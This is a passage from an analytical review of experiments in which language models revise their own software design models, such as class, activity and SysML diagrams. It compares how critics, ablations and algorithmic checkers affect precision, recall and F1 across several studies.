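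An engineering study gives weaker support to the idea that poor drafts benefit most. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), language-model agents wrote and refined equations for how materials deform. On data from brain tissue, where an accurate model was hard to obtain, the first refinement brought a small improvement and the second brought none. On two sets of rubber data, the results varied too much to show any trend. The paper concludes that refinement helps most where the first proposals leave the most room for improvement, but it measured how well the equations fitted the data, not recall.

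### Asking only for what is missing

A prompt like the one Kourani and colleagues used lets the model add, delete or rearrange. Gleaning, which prompts the model only for what it has missed, is a more direct way to raise recall. Microsoft's GraphRAG (2024), a system that answers questions about large collections of text, popularised the technique.

After a model lists the entities in a passage, such as people, places and organisations, GraphRAG prompts it to check whether the list is complete and forces a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is no, the next prompt states that many entities were missed and instructs the model to add them. The cycle can repeat up to a fixed number of rounds, and each round adds entities without changing those already listed.

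Extra rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, increased the number of entity references GraphRAG extracted. The published comparison counted these references without checking whether they were correct, so it is evidence that the prompt produces additions, but not that it raises recall. The prompt may also encourage wrong additions, because its wording states that many entities were missed even if the model had identified only one omission.

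In *Automate Knowledge Concept Tagging on Math Questions with LLMs* (2024), by contrast, revision raised precision and, according to the paper, may have lowered recall. Models judged whether each math question matched a given concept, then rechecked only the matches they had accepted. This check could remove a wrong match but could not recover one that the model had rejected. GPT-4 benefited more than weaker models such as Llama 2 70B, whose results hardly changed.

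The stages in the state-machine study fall between gleaning and an open request for improvements. In each stage, the model is prompted for one type of element, which directs its attention to gaps, but it can also replace elements already in the draft. This may explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced so many new elements with almost no net gain in correct ones. Adding the new elements without replacing any would have prevented any loss of correct elements, though it might have lowered precision.

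### Reviews of class diagrams

Two studies of class diagrams added a review step but reported its effect only as F1. *NOMAD* divides the work of drawing a diagram among four agents, each a model with its own role. An optional fifth agent, the verifier, receives the finished diagram and the requirements and corrects inconsistencies. The test case was Northwind, a sample business database whose reference diagram has 21 classes and 212 elements in all.

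The verifier left the scores for classes unchanged and had its largest effect on attributes, where F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.62 with GPT-4o and from 0.41 to 0.69 with DeepSeek V3. The paper credits the verifier with recovering attributes that the other agents had omitted or misclassified. If so, recall rose. But removing wrong attributes would also have raised F1, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't measure which errors the verifier corrected or introduced.

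Much of the gain with GPT-4o may also have reversed a loss caused by splitting the task among agents. A single prompt to GPT-4o scored 0.59 on attributes. Splitting the task lowered the score to 0.44, and the verifier raised it to slightly above 0.59. The verifier is still useful, because the agents drew relationships much better than the single prompt did. But the gain is weaker evidence that a review would find missing attributes in an ordinary draft.

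Second-hand evidence suggests that self-review can improve both recall and precision. In a 2025 study by Amalfitano and others, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reconstructed software architecture from code. Baryshnikov and colleagues, who cite the study, report that prompts for self-reflection reduced both omissions and hallucinations.

The most recent experiment is less encouraging. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested three open models from 2025, the largest of them Qwen3-32B, on 13 class diagrams. They first improved the prompt by asking the model to identify every entity, action and constraint, justify each class with a quotation from the requirements, and reread the requirements for completeness before finishing. This raised average F1 by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points. Adding a separate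 review afterward lowered F1 by 1.0 and 1.3 points for two of the models and raised it by 0.8 for the third.

The review may have done poorly because it compared the model's written reasoning with the code for the diagram, looking for steps that the model had dropped, invented or contradicted. Such a review can restore a class that is in the reasoning but missing from the diagram, but it is unlikely to find one that is missing from both. Rahmanian and colleagues similarly argue that matching the diagram to the reasoning doesn't help if the reasoning is wrong. They also caution against concluding that better prompts beat reviews in general, because the prompt and the review targeted different faults.

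Unlike Abdulkarim and colleagues, they ran significance tests. The improved prompt beat the plain one for all three models. However, of the six comparisons with the plain prompt, including those with the review added, only three remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The tests were on F1, and none compared diagrams directly before and after the review, so they can't establish whether the review itself changed recall. That would require separate precision and recall figures, which the state-machine study provides but doesn't test for significance.

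## Experiments in which revision raised precision

Revision can also improve a design mainly by removing elements. In *MoRe*, the class-diagram system whose matcher and rule checker were discussed earlier, a short prompt produces an ordinary draft, and three further steps correct it, simplify it and check it against rules. For the most part, these steps raised precision and hardly changed recall, the reverse of what happened with GPT-4o's state machines.

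### A pipeline that mostly deletes

The researchers decided what the steps should look for by collecting 60 drafts from DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B and listing the recurring faults. The most common, at 34.1%, was an attribute or relationship that other parts of the diagram already imply, such as a person's full name stored alongside a first and last name. The second most common, at 18.2%, was an inheritance link where an ordinary relationship belonged. The percentages for all eight kinds of fault add up to 100, so they are apparently shares of the faults found, not of the drafts.

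The only omissions on the list are missing or uninformative relationship names. The researchers left out missing classes because they feared false alarms, but did not test whether that fear was justified. By the threshold rule for additions, new classes would have improved DeepSeek V3.2's final diagrams if more than about 41% of them had been correct, which may be achievable.

The correction step uses two prompts, one to replace vague relationship names such as "has" and one to find misused concepts, such as a class that stands for a plain number.

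In the reduction step, the model compares the diagram with the requirements and simplifies it, using explicit criteria for what is essential:

- a class, if it holds data or relationships or provides some behaviour
- an attribute, if the requirements mention it and nothing else in the diagram determines it
- a relationship, if the system has to store it

In *MoRe*'s example, this step deletes a company's address because the requirements do not imply one. The loop did not remove the same error in the earlier company example, where the critic checked only for omissions.

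Finally, a program scans the diagram with its ten rules, most of which delete something. It fixes five kinds of problem itself, for instance by removing a department_id attribute from a class that already has a relationship to Department. For the other five, it sends the model a description of the suspected problem, and the model determines whether it is real, such as whether one relationship follows from two others.

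### Results by model

The test set has 30 problems, with requirements of 4 to 30 sentences and reference designs of 3 to 15 classes. Four open-weight models from 2025 each attempted each problem five times. Each cell below gives F1 for the single prompt, then for the full pipeline, both averaged over the five runs.

| | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
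|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0.774 → 0.828 | 0.756 → 0.822 | 0.770 → 0.832 | 0.728 → 0.716 |
| Attributes | 0.662 → 0.696 | 0.728 → 0.750 | 0.616 → 0.748 | 0.654 → 0.624 |
| Relationships | 0.510 → 0.544 | 0.492 → 0.564 | 0.440 → 0.574 | 0.312 → 0.324 |
| Inheritance links | 0.590 → 0.708 | 0.552 → 0.618 | 0.576 → 0.646 | 0.396 → 0.194 |
| Enumerations | 0.726 → 0.768 | 0.650 → 0.760 | 0.610 → 0.770 | 0.490 → 0.300 |
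| Enumeration values | 0.718 → 0.756 | 0.612 → 0.726 | 0.502 → 0.750 | 0.430 → 0.254 |

The three larger models improved on all six types of element. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained the most. With the full pipeline, it outscored single-prompted DeepSeek V3.2, a model more than 20 times its size, on every type. However, the pipeline needs at least five model calls per diagram, and the study did not allow extra attempts with the single prompt to compensate.

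The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, hardly changed on classes, attributes and relationships and lost between 0.18 and 0.20 on the other three types. Its logs show that it often wrote diagrams with invalid syntax and failed to follow the instructions. The parser skips anything it cannot read, so each time this model rewrote a diagram, it probably risked losing elements that were correct in its draft.

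It is also unclear how well the gains would carry over to new problems. The researchers compiled their list of faults from 60 drafts, exactly the number that two models would produce by working through the 30 test problems. If the drafts did come from those problems, the researchers wrote the critic's instructions after seeing the faults they would test it on.

### Removing one step at a time

*MoRe* includes an ablation, an experiment that switches off one component at a time to see what it contributes. These are the F1 scores for DeepSeek V3.2:

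| Steps after the draft | Classes | Attributes | Relationships | Inheritance links | Enumerations | Enumeration values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single prompt) | 0.774 | 0.662 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.726 | 0.718 |
| Correction and rules | 0.780 | 0.592 | 0.476 | 0.628 | 0.672 | 0.622 |
| Reduction and rules | 0.822 | 0.702 | 0.546 | 0.638 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Correction and reduction | 0.810 | 0.666 | 0.554 | 0.674 | 0.716 | 0.686 |
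| All three | 0.828 | 0.696 | 0.544 | 0.708 | 0.768 | 0.756 |

Reduction contributed most to precision. Without it, precision fell significantly for all six types of element, while recall did not change significantly for any. The paper's text reports a significant drop in precision for only five types, but its p-values are below 0.05 for all six. Those p-values are based on sets of five repeated runs, not 30 separate problems. Leaving out the rules had a weaker effect in the same direction, with significant losses of precision for classes and inheritance links.

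For this part of the experiment, the researchers published p-values for precision and recall but not the scores themselves, so the size of the change in precision is unknown. The F1 scores for attributes, 0.696 with reduction and 0.592 without it, allow a rough estimate of how many surplus attributes reduction removed. F1 is 2m / (d + r), where m is the number of matches, d is the number of attributes in the design, and r is the number in the reference. If m was the same in both versions, the version without reduction had about 0.5m more attributes, so reduction removed roughly 50 surplus attributes for every 100 correct ones in the final diagrams.

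Some of that surplus arose after the drafts were written. Diagrams revised with correction and rules but no reduction scored lower than the unrevised drafts on attributes, relationships, enumerations and enumeration values. Most likely, the model added things while correcting the diagram, and reduction then removed these along with the draft's own excess. For DeepSeek V3.2, skipping the correction step would have lowered scores very little, except on inheritance links.

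The results with Qwen3-Coder-480B were more mixed. Removing reduction significantly lowered precision for attributes, enumerations and enumeration values. It also raised recall for enumeration values, so reduction was deleting some correct ones. Reduction made precision worse for inheritance links, since F1 was higher without it (0.710 against 0.618) and recall hardly differed.

The correction step raised Qwen3-Coder-480B's recall for classes and lowered its precision. That is possible only if the diagrams ended up with more classes, so the step added both correct and incorrect classes, even though its instructions concerned names and misused concepts. A model that has to rewrite the whole diagram can change anything in it.

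In *MoRe*, Chen, Shen and He acknowledge that their steps help less when the draft omits a lot, and they suggest combining these steps with a method that raises recall. They had already built one in *A Model Is Not Built By A Single Prompt* (2024), where splitting the modelling task into a series of questions improved recall and F1 for most of the systems they tested.

### An open-ended critic for classes and attributes

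The comparison method in the same experiment, from *Multi-step Iterative Automated Domain Modeling with Large Language Models* (Yujing Yang and colleagues, 2024), also includes a self-critique, but a less directed one. The method builds a class diagram in four stages. The model identifies classes and attributes, looks for a "player-role" pattern (one person or thing that can act in several roles, each with its own class), criticises and improves the result, and then adds relationships. The critique therefore can't catch a wrong relationship.

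*MoRe* describes this method as state of the art, but on the paper's own problems the method did worse than a single prompt in all 24 comparisons (four models, with six types of element each). With DeepSeek V3.2, its F1 was 0.720 on classes and 0.360 on relationships, against 0.774 and 0.510 for the single prompt. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, its F1 on classes was 0.358, against 0.770 for the single prompt.

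The researchers blame errors that pass from one stage to the next, and suggest that mid-sized models struggle with the method's longer prompts. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers were testing a competitor's method on their own benchmark with their own matcher. The models were also newer than the method, which may have made a single prompt harder to beat. Searching for roles also tends to produce classes like Manager in the company example, which count as errors if the reference represents the role as a relationship. The comparison reports only F1, so it doesn't show whether the method added too many elements or missed too many.

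Another experiment, in *SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), gives separate figures and a more favourable result. The team, which includes four of the method's original authors, rebuilt the stages as a state machine that controls which prompt comes next. They added an inspection step in which the model can decide to go back and redo an earlier stage. They scored only class names, on eight problems with 135 classes in total.

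| | Precision, single prompt | Precision, staged | Recall, single prompt | Recall, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.552 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.812 | 0.898 | 0.475 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.904 | 0.894 | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.641 | 0.677 |

Recall rose for all five models, all from 2024, by an average of nine points. Precision fell for four of them, usually by about a point or less, and rose only for the smallest. The critique could propose any improvement. Single-prompt drafts had a precision near 0.9 and a recall near 0.6, so they had far more missing classes than surplus ones. The study doesn't isolate the critique's effect, so some or all of the gain may have come from the first stage, in which the model lists every relevant noun in the requirements before choosing any classes.

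### Critics that can only say no

Outside design work, some loops let the critic decide only whether to keep or reject something the first pass accepted. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) applied such a filter to emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Senior members used the emails to discuss whether projects had succeeded after a probationary period. GPT-4o (2024) read 3,149 of them, decided whether each one relied on any of six kinds of reason, such as the quality of a project's mentors, and wrote a short justification for every decision.

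The prompts had reached F1 scores of 0.74 to 1.00 on a test set. But when one of the researchers checked 60 positive labels of each kind from the full collection, between 8% and 53% were wrong. For the four kinds with the most errors, a second call to GPT-4o reread each positively labelled email together with the justification, and confirmed or vetoed the label. The published rates imply the following counts for the 60 checked labels:

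| Kind of reason | Right before | Kept by the critic | Right among those kept | Precision | Right labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors' involvement | 28 of 60 | 26 | 21 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 7 |
| Technology and market | 32 of 60 | 37 | 30 | 0.53 → 0.81 | 2 |
| Fit with Apache's culture | 44 of 60 | 45 | 41 | 0.73 → 0.91 | 3 |
| Compliance with policy | 48 of 60 | 53 | 48 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0 |

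Estimated F1 over the whole collection rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentors, from 0.52 to 0.69 for technology and market, and by 0.04 to 0.05 for the other two. For mentors, the critic also removed a quarter of the correct labels, and 21% of its 34 vetoes were mistaken. F1 still rose because deletions raise it as long as the share of mistaken ones is below half the original F1, which was about 28% here.

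These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Dunivin and colleagues used the same 60 labels of each kind to decide what the critic should look for and to test how well it did so. They also drew 150 new emails at random, but the rarer reasons appeared in only a few of them, so the F1 estimates still rely on the earlier labels.

An email can give several grounds for one label, and the critic tended to reject the label if it found fault with any of them. The researchers had to state twice in the critic's instructions that a label should stand if even one ground was valid, and the critic still sometimes rejected such labels. For two of the four kinds, they also added warnings about particular mistakes, such as treating a writer's mention of being a mentor as evidence about the quality of mentoring.

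An older study, *Automate Knowledge Concept Tagging on Math Questions with LLMs*, found a similar sensitivity to wording. Models tended to reverse their first answer, whatever it was, when the second prompt contained phrases such as "are you sure", so the researchers switched to neutral wording. They had the critic recheck only accepted matches because teachers would use the tags to search for questions, which made false matches a more serious problem than missed ones.

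The first pass suited a filter because it found most of the true matches but also accepted many false ones. Mismatched pairs outnumbered matched ones by about eight to one, and with the best instructions but no examples, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of only 0.48. Llama 2 70B left even more errors to remove, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.17. But a filter only helps if the critic can recognise the errors, and this model hardly benefited from reflection.

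### Why such a filter cannot raise recall

Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails give a certain reason, and the first pass labels 150 emails, 80 of them correctly. The critic reads only those 150, so it never sees the 20 emails that the first pass missed. A perfect critic would therefore raise precision from 0.53 to 1.00 and leave recall at 0.80. Each correct label that a critic mistakenly rejected would lower recall. If the first pass has recall R, a filter can raise F1 to at most 2R / (1 + R), which is 0.89 here.

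Because of this ceiling, Dunivin and colleagues' main practical advice is to accept borderline cases in the first pass, which raises R, and let the critic remove the extra errors later. Checking only the positives also takes little work, since they made up 15% of the labels in this study. The advice applies when true cases are rare. When they are common, the first pass is likely to miss a meaningful number of them. For that situation, the researchers propose running the critic on rejected cases too, with its rule reversed so that one valid ground is enough to turn a no into a yes, but they report no test of this.

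Reversing the rule is straightforward for emails because every rejected email can be reread, but a design has no list of rejected elements. The office class missing from the company diagram was never a candidate that the model rejected, so a critic has to generate it, and can just as easily generate classes that don't belong.

Deleting elements from a design is also more complicated because they depend on each other. *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (2026) starts with a diagram of all the classes in a program and has a model sort them into those that represent something in the business and those that exist only for technical reasons. The method then removes the technical classes. If two business classes were connected only through a technical class, deleting it would cut the link between them, so the method also restores such indirect relationships.

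### Looking for omissions or looking for excess

A critic that looks for omissions, as in gleaning, typically errs by inventing something. One that looks for excess, as in the reduction step or the email filter, is more likely to delete something correct. An open-ended critic can add or delete, so the state of the draft probably matters more. That would explain why the staged method in *SHERPA* mostly raised recall.

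The ablation in *MoRe* is the best evidence that the instructions themselves affect the results. The model, the problems and the matcher stayed the same, and adding or removing the instruction to simplify changed DeepSeek V3.2's precision on every type of element but had little effect on recall. Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence, because the study that found a gain in recall on GPT-4o's state machines and the one that found a gain in precision on DeepSeek's class diagrams differ in nearly everything, including how much the drafts had left out.

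Models don't always follow the instructions for a revision step. Qwen3-Coder-480B added classes during a step that was supposed to fix names and concepts, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost elements because it couldn't write valid diagrams. A filter that can only accept or reject avoids both problems, since the critic never rewrites the design. When a loop lets the model rewrite, it makes sense to put the search for excess elements after any step that might add them. DeepSeek V3.2's reduction step had to remove excess elements introduced by the correction step as well as those in the draft.

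## Experiments with an algorithmic checker in the loop

*MoRe* applied its ten rules last, after a model had corrected and simplified the diagram. In other systems, a program is the main critic, and the model revises its design until the program finds no more errors. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, counts twelve studies that use iterative or repair-based methods.

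*The Impact of Critique on LLM-Based Model Generation from Natural Language* (Khamsepour, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compares critiques from an algorithmic checker with critiques from an LLM. Its system, LADEX, turns written procedures into activity diagrams, which are flowcharts of actions and decisions.

### How LADEX works

LADEX has six structural constraints:

- The diagram has exactly one initial node.
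- It has at least one end node.
- Nothing leads into the initial node.
- Nothing leads out of an end node.
- Every decision has at least two exits, each labelled with a condition.
- A path runs from the initial node to every other node.

A short program can test six of the eleven constraints without reading the procedure. The other five, the alignment constraints, require the diagram to reflect what the text describes, and only a model tests them. The prompt for the first draft already contains all eleven, so the loop's advantage over a single pass can't come from better instructions.

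In the paper's worked example, part of the procedure applies only when a soft restart is not possible. The first draft breaks two structural constraints and three alignment constraints. The critique lists these violations, and one item covers two of them because a missing flow both leaves a decision without enough labelled exits and departs from the text. The model then receives the text, the constraints, the draft, any earlier rejected drafts and the critique, and writes a complete new diagram. The new diagram is structurally sound, and all its labels resemble those in the reference design.

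Soundness alone would not have guaranteed this. Khamsepour and colleagues show another diagram of the same procedure that satisfies all six structural constraints and has equally good labels, but its flow doesn't match the text.

The loop stops when the critic finds no violations. If violations remain after five revisions, LADEX discards the diagram and starts again, though it never restarted more than once for the same diagram. The researchers compared a single pass with four versions of the loop, in which either a program or a model checked the structure, with or without a model checking alignment.

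### The test

The experiments used two sets of procedures. The first contains 20 product-configuration documents from Ciena, a maker of network equipment, with reference designs averaging 29 nodes. The second is a random sample of 200 procedures from PAGED, a public collection of shorter procedures, with reference designs averaging 10.5 nodes. GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini ran on both sets, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ran only on PAGED because Ciena restricted which models could process its documents. All three models date from 2025, and only GPT-4.1 Mini does no extended reasoning before it answers. Each combination of model and method ran five times.

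The study's "correctness" and "completeness" scores correspond to precision and recall over nodes. It uses two matchers to pair nodes between diagrams. One is an algorithm that starts at the initial nodes of both diagrams and follows the arrows, pairing each next step with the most similar next step in the other diagram. As published, the algorithm sets no minimum similarity, so two nodes with unrelated labels can match if nothing better follows the same step. The other matcher is o4-mini, which also generated some of the diagrams. Compared with experts' manual pairings on a few diagrams, o4-mini's pairings had an F1 of 96% for Ciena and 91% for PAGED. The two matchers ranked the five methods in nearly the same order.

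### A program or a model as the structural critic

This table gives the percentage of final diagrams that broke at least one structural constraint:

| | GPT-4.1 Mini, Ciena | o4-mini, Ciena | GPT-4.1 Mini, PAGED | o4-mini, PAGED | DeepSeek, PAGED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 49 | 12 | 23.5 | 1.2 | 23.3 |
| Model checks structure | 58 | 3 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Model checks structure and alignment | 42 | 13 | 20.1 | 0.7 | 21.6 |
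| Program checks structure, with or without a model checking alignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design of the loop, which releases a diagram only after the program finds no violations. The experiment also shows that the models could always satisfy the program, with at most one restart. The rows for model critics are more surprising, because every diagram in them had also passed its critic. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini approved 201 broken PAGED diagrams out of 1,000 when it checked both structure and alignment.

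The number of model calls suggests that most broken drafts were never revised. With a model as critic, the loop needs one call for the draft and one for the critique, and each revision adds two more. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 2.18 calls when it checked only structure on the Ciena documents, so it can have revised at most about 9% of its drafts, even though roughly half of them were probably broken. The rise from 49% to 58% in the table is therefore more likely due to chance than to damage done by revision.

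o4-mini made the opposite mistake. On the same documents it averaged 5.14 calls, or about 1.6 revisions per diagram, whereas 0.16 revisions were enough to satisfy the program. Since only about one draft in eight was broken, o4-mini must have objected to many sound ones. DeepSeek averaged about 3.6 revisions on PAGED and still left 17.6% of its diagrams broken.

Precision and recall followed the same pattern. Four loops, two datasets and two matchers give 16 comparisons with the single pass. Under a test that treats the runs as unpaired, the loops did significantly better on precision in 11 comparisons and on recall in 12, and the single pass never did significantly better. Loops in which a program checked structure did significantly better on both measures in all eight of their comparisons. Loops in which a model checked structure did so in three of eight on precision and four of eight on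 recall, and none of these were on the Ciena documents.

In all eight direct comparisons between the two kinds of structural critic, the program did better on both precision and recall, by an average of 17 and 15 percentage points respectively.

### How repairing form raised both measures

Precision and recall rose by similar amounts here, whereas in most of the earlier results one rose much more than the other. The even gain probably comes from the scoring. Khamsepour and colleagues don't state how they scored broken diagrams, but both matchers accept only structurally sound ones, so the team must have either left broken diagrams out of the average or given them a default score.

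The results almost entirely rule out the first possibility. For GPT-4.1 Mini on PAGED, recall was 75% with the single pass and 97% with the loop in which a program checked structure and alignment was not checked. This loop does not change sound drafts, and about 76% of the drafts were sound. If the 75% were an average over sound drafts only, the repaired drafts would have needed a recall of about 170% to bring the loop's overall average to 97%.

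A default score of zero fits the figures well. If the default is zero, the average for sound drafts is the reported average divided by the share of drafts that were sound. The table compares this average for the single pass, calculated from the o4-mini matcher's scores, with the program-only loop. All figures are percentages.

| | Sound drafts | Recall, single pass | Recall, sound drafts only | Recall, loop | Precision, single pass | Precision, sound drafts only | Precision, loop |
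|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Ciena | 51.0 | 45.4 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 41.2 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| o4-mini, Ciena | 88.0 | 79.7 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, PAGED | 76.5 | 74.7 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| o4-mini, PAGED | 98.8 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 84.5 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek, PAGED | 76.7 | 73.4 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 67.9 | 88.5 | 86.7 |

The loop's scores are within about three points of the scores for sound drafts in every row, so almost all of the improvement probably comes from diagrams that went from zero to an ordinary score.

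The threshold rules for additions and deletions don't cover revisions that change only an arrow, not the nodes. A diagram whose ten nodes are all correct still scores zero on both precision and recall if an arrow leads out of its end node. Deleting that arrow raises both to 100%.

A score of zero makes sense if another program has to run the diagram and would reject it. But it greatly exaggerates the fault, and therefore the benefit of the loop, if the diagram is for an engineer who could delete the arrow in a few seconds.

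*Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives the model an error list and one chance to repair an invalid file, but it reports the share of valid files separately and computes quality scores only for the valid ones. A repair therefore can't inflate the quality scores in this way. However, a model may look good because its hardest cases produced invalid files and were dropped. The benchmark excluded six of its 17 models for producing too few valid files.

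Fixing the form of a diagram can also improve its content. For example, a decision with only one exit may lack a whole branch, and adding that branch restores the missing steps. However, the LADEX figures show little sign of a large effect. Assuming broken drafts scored zero, GPT-4.1 Mini's repaired PAGED diagrams had a recall of about 96% and a precision of about 72%, compared with 98% and 86% for drafts that were sound from the start. The repairs may have satisfied the constraints by adding nodes that didn't belong, or the broken drafts may have been of harder procedures.

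Some of these repairs were fresh starts. On the Ciena documents, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 3.77 calls in the program-only loop. If about half its drafts were broken, the broken ones needed an average of between five and six extra calls each, which is more than the five revisions LADEX allows before it starts again.

### Adding a check of meaning

Once a program was checking structure, having a model check alignment as well changed little. Out of eight comparisons (two measures, two datasets and two matchers), only one was significant, a gain in precision on PAGED according to the algorithmic matcher. For o4-mini, averaged over both datasets and matchers:

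| | Precision | Recall | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks structure | 86% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Program checks structure, model checks alignment | 86% | 92% | 4.91 |

With o4-mini, the method that uses fewer calls averaged 1.08 per diagram. The first draft nearly always passed, so this method is close to a single pass with an occasional revision. The alignment check takes about 4.5 times as many calls and raises recall by two points.

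The measured effect on precision depends on the matcher. On the Ciena documents, o4-mini's recall rose under both matchers when it checked alignment, but its precision fell from 91% to 87% under the o4-mini matcher and rose from 85% to 86% under the algorithmic one. The fall could mean that the critic prompted the model to add nodes that the expert had left out, but this is only a possibility, given 20 documents and two matchers that disagree. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the same documents, precision and recall both fell under the algorithmic matcher.

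The effect may be small partly because there was little left to find. On PAGED, recall was already around 97% for two of the three models. That doesn't explain why precision on PAGED stayed below 90% for all three models, even when the critic read the text and looked for departures from it.

### Why long critiques led to over-editing

Without an alignment check, replacing the model's structural check with an algorithmic one reduced the number of model calls, as expected, since the algorithm doesn't raise false alarms about structure. But when a model also checked alignment, the same replacement made GPT-4.1 Mini use about three times as many calls. On the Ciena documents, the average rose from 3.09 to 13.50.

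Khamsepour and colleagues attribute this to the length of the critiques. A model that checks everything at once can link two violations to the same cause, as it did with the missing flow in the worked example. When a program and a model check separately, they report the same missing flow twice, once as a structural violation and once as an alignment violation. Given these longer lists, GPT-4.1 Mini sometimes changed more of the diagram than necessary, which could introduce new faults and lead to another round.

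The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't report how many edits were unnecessary, and some of the increase has a simpler cause. When GPT-4.1 Mini was its own structural critic, it often stopped while the diagram was still broken (42% of the time on the Ciena documents). With the program as the structural critic, the loop has to continue until the diagram passes both critics in the same round.

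Strictness can't explain all of it, though. With the program alone, GPT-4.1 Mini needed about three revisions per Ciena diagram, and adding the alignment check roughly doubled that number. Either over-editing or false alarms from the alignment critic would produce this increase.

o4-mini used about the same number of calls either way. DeepSeek, the other reasoning model, used about half as many again on PAGED (6.47 instead of 4.24), which is more than the "little to no" increase that the paper reports for reasoning models. Merging duplicate complaints before the model reads them would be an easy way to test the explanation, and would probably do no harm.

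### When the only test is acceptance

A larger and more recent experiment does not score content. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) had models describe engineered systems in SysML v2, a language that represents a system's parts and their connections as text. After each draft, a commercial-grade checker called SysIDE reports errors such as references to things that don't exist. The next prompt contains the original request, the latest draft and the errors. The loop ends only when SysIDE reports no errors.

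The researchers tested four models from late 2025 and early 2026 on 151 requests from an existing benchmark, making 604 cases. They compared each first draft with its own final version, so differences between requests or between separate first drafts can't explain the gain.

| | Drafts accepted at once | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 41.7% | 100% |
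| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 | 41.1% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 39.1% | 100% |
| All | 51.2% | 100% |

Acceptance reached 84.4% after one repair, 94.4% after two and 99.7% after four. The last two cases took between five and seven repairs. As with LADEX, a loop that can end only in acceptance has a 100% acceptance rate if it always ends, so the speed is more informative than the final rate. Each of the first three rounds removed about two thirds of the remaining failures.

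The study did not test retries without the error messages, but its figures allow an estimate. If every new draft had the same chance of acceptance as that model's first drafts, one extra attempt would bring overall acceptance to 73%, and two would bring it to 84%. These estimates are generous, because harder requests would tend to fail repeatedly. With the same number of calls, the loop reached 84% and 94%, so the error messages helped.

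The error messages would have helped more if the models had always acted on them. LaVoie and colleagues followed 1,502 messages from one version to the next and found that 240 recurred. In 155 of those cases, SysIDE flagged exactly the same text again, which suggests that the model hadn't changed it. In the other 85, the model had apparently changed the text without fixing the error.

None of this measures whether the design is right. In one of the study's examples, a wheel's outer diameter depends on the height of its tire, but the tire has only a width, so SysIDE rejects the definition. A model could remove the error by giving the tire a height or by deleting the outer diameter, but the deletion might discard something that the request asked for. An almost empty description would presumably pass too.

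LaVoie and colleagues state that they did not test meaning and that a description can pass every check while misrepresenting the system. They released all 1,043 versions the models wrote, and the benchmark includes reference designs, so someone could still count what the repairs added and deleted. If they had scored rejected drafts as zero, as LADEX apparently does, average precision and recall would have roughly doubled after repair, even if the accepted versions were no better in content than the drafts that passed the first time.

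### Faults that a checker cannot report

Newer models still repair form much more reliably than meaning. In *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*, Aryashad and Jin (2026) took 100 systems, each described by a text and five linked diagrams, and damaged one diagram at a time. Three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol) then had to restore the damaged diagram exactly without changing anything else.

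When the damage stopped the diagram from rendering, the prompt included the renderer's error message, and the models succeeded in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. They succeeded in 48.3% to 64.3% of cases when the diagram still rendered but contradicted the text or the other diagrams, which produced no error message. The two kinds of damage also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the message alone.

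Success at repairing meaning also depended on whether the fault was visible in the diagram:

| Damage | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relationship | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| Renamed element | 70% | 81% | 84% |
| Deleted relationship | 37% | 32% | 40% |
| Deleted requirement | 8% | 8% | 9% |

A deleted requirement, unlike a reversed arrow, leaves nothing in the diagram to edit. In one case, the deleted requirement was the supply-voltage range of a brake controller. Sol didn't restore it and instead reversed a correct relationship between two other requirements. The resulting diagram rendered without errors, so a loop that relied on the renderer would have accepted it.

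These results are less favourable to additive revision than Ahmed and colleagues' finding that critics of sequence diagrams raised more real issues when they started from the requirements. However, noticing that a requirement is missing is easier than restoring it exactly, and a model that added the right requirement in a slightly different form could have failed Aryashad and Jin's test.

Their second task allows more than one valid answer, but its results support the same conclusion. The prompt described a change to one diagram, and the models had to update the others to match. F1 was 82% to 99% when the change removed an element and only 40% to 43% when it added one. The models often left the related diagrams untouched because the new element's name didn't yet appear in them.

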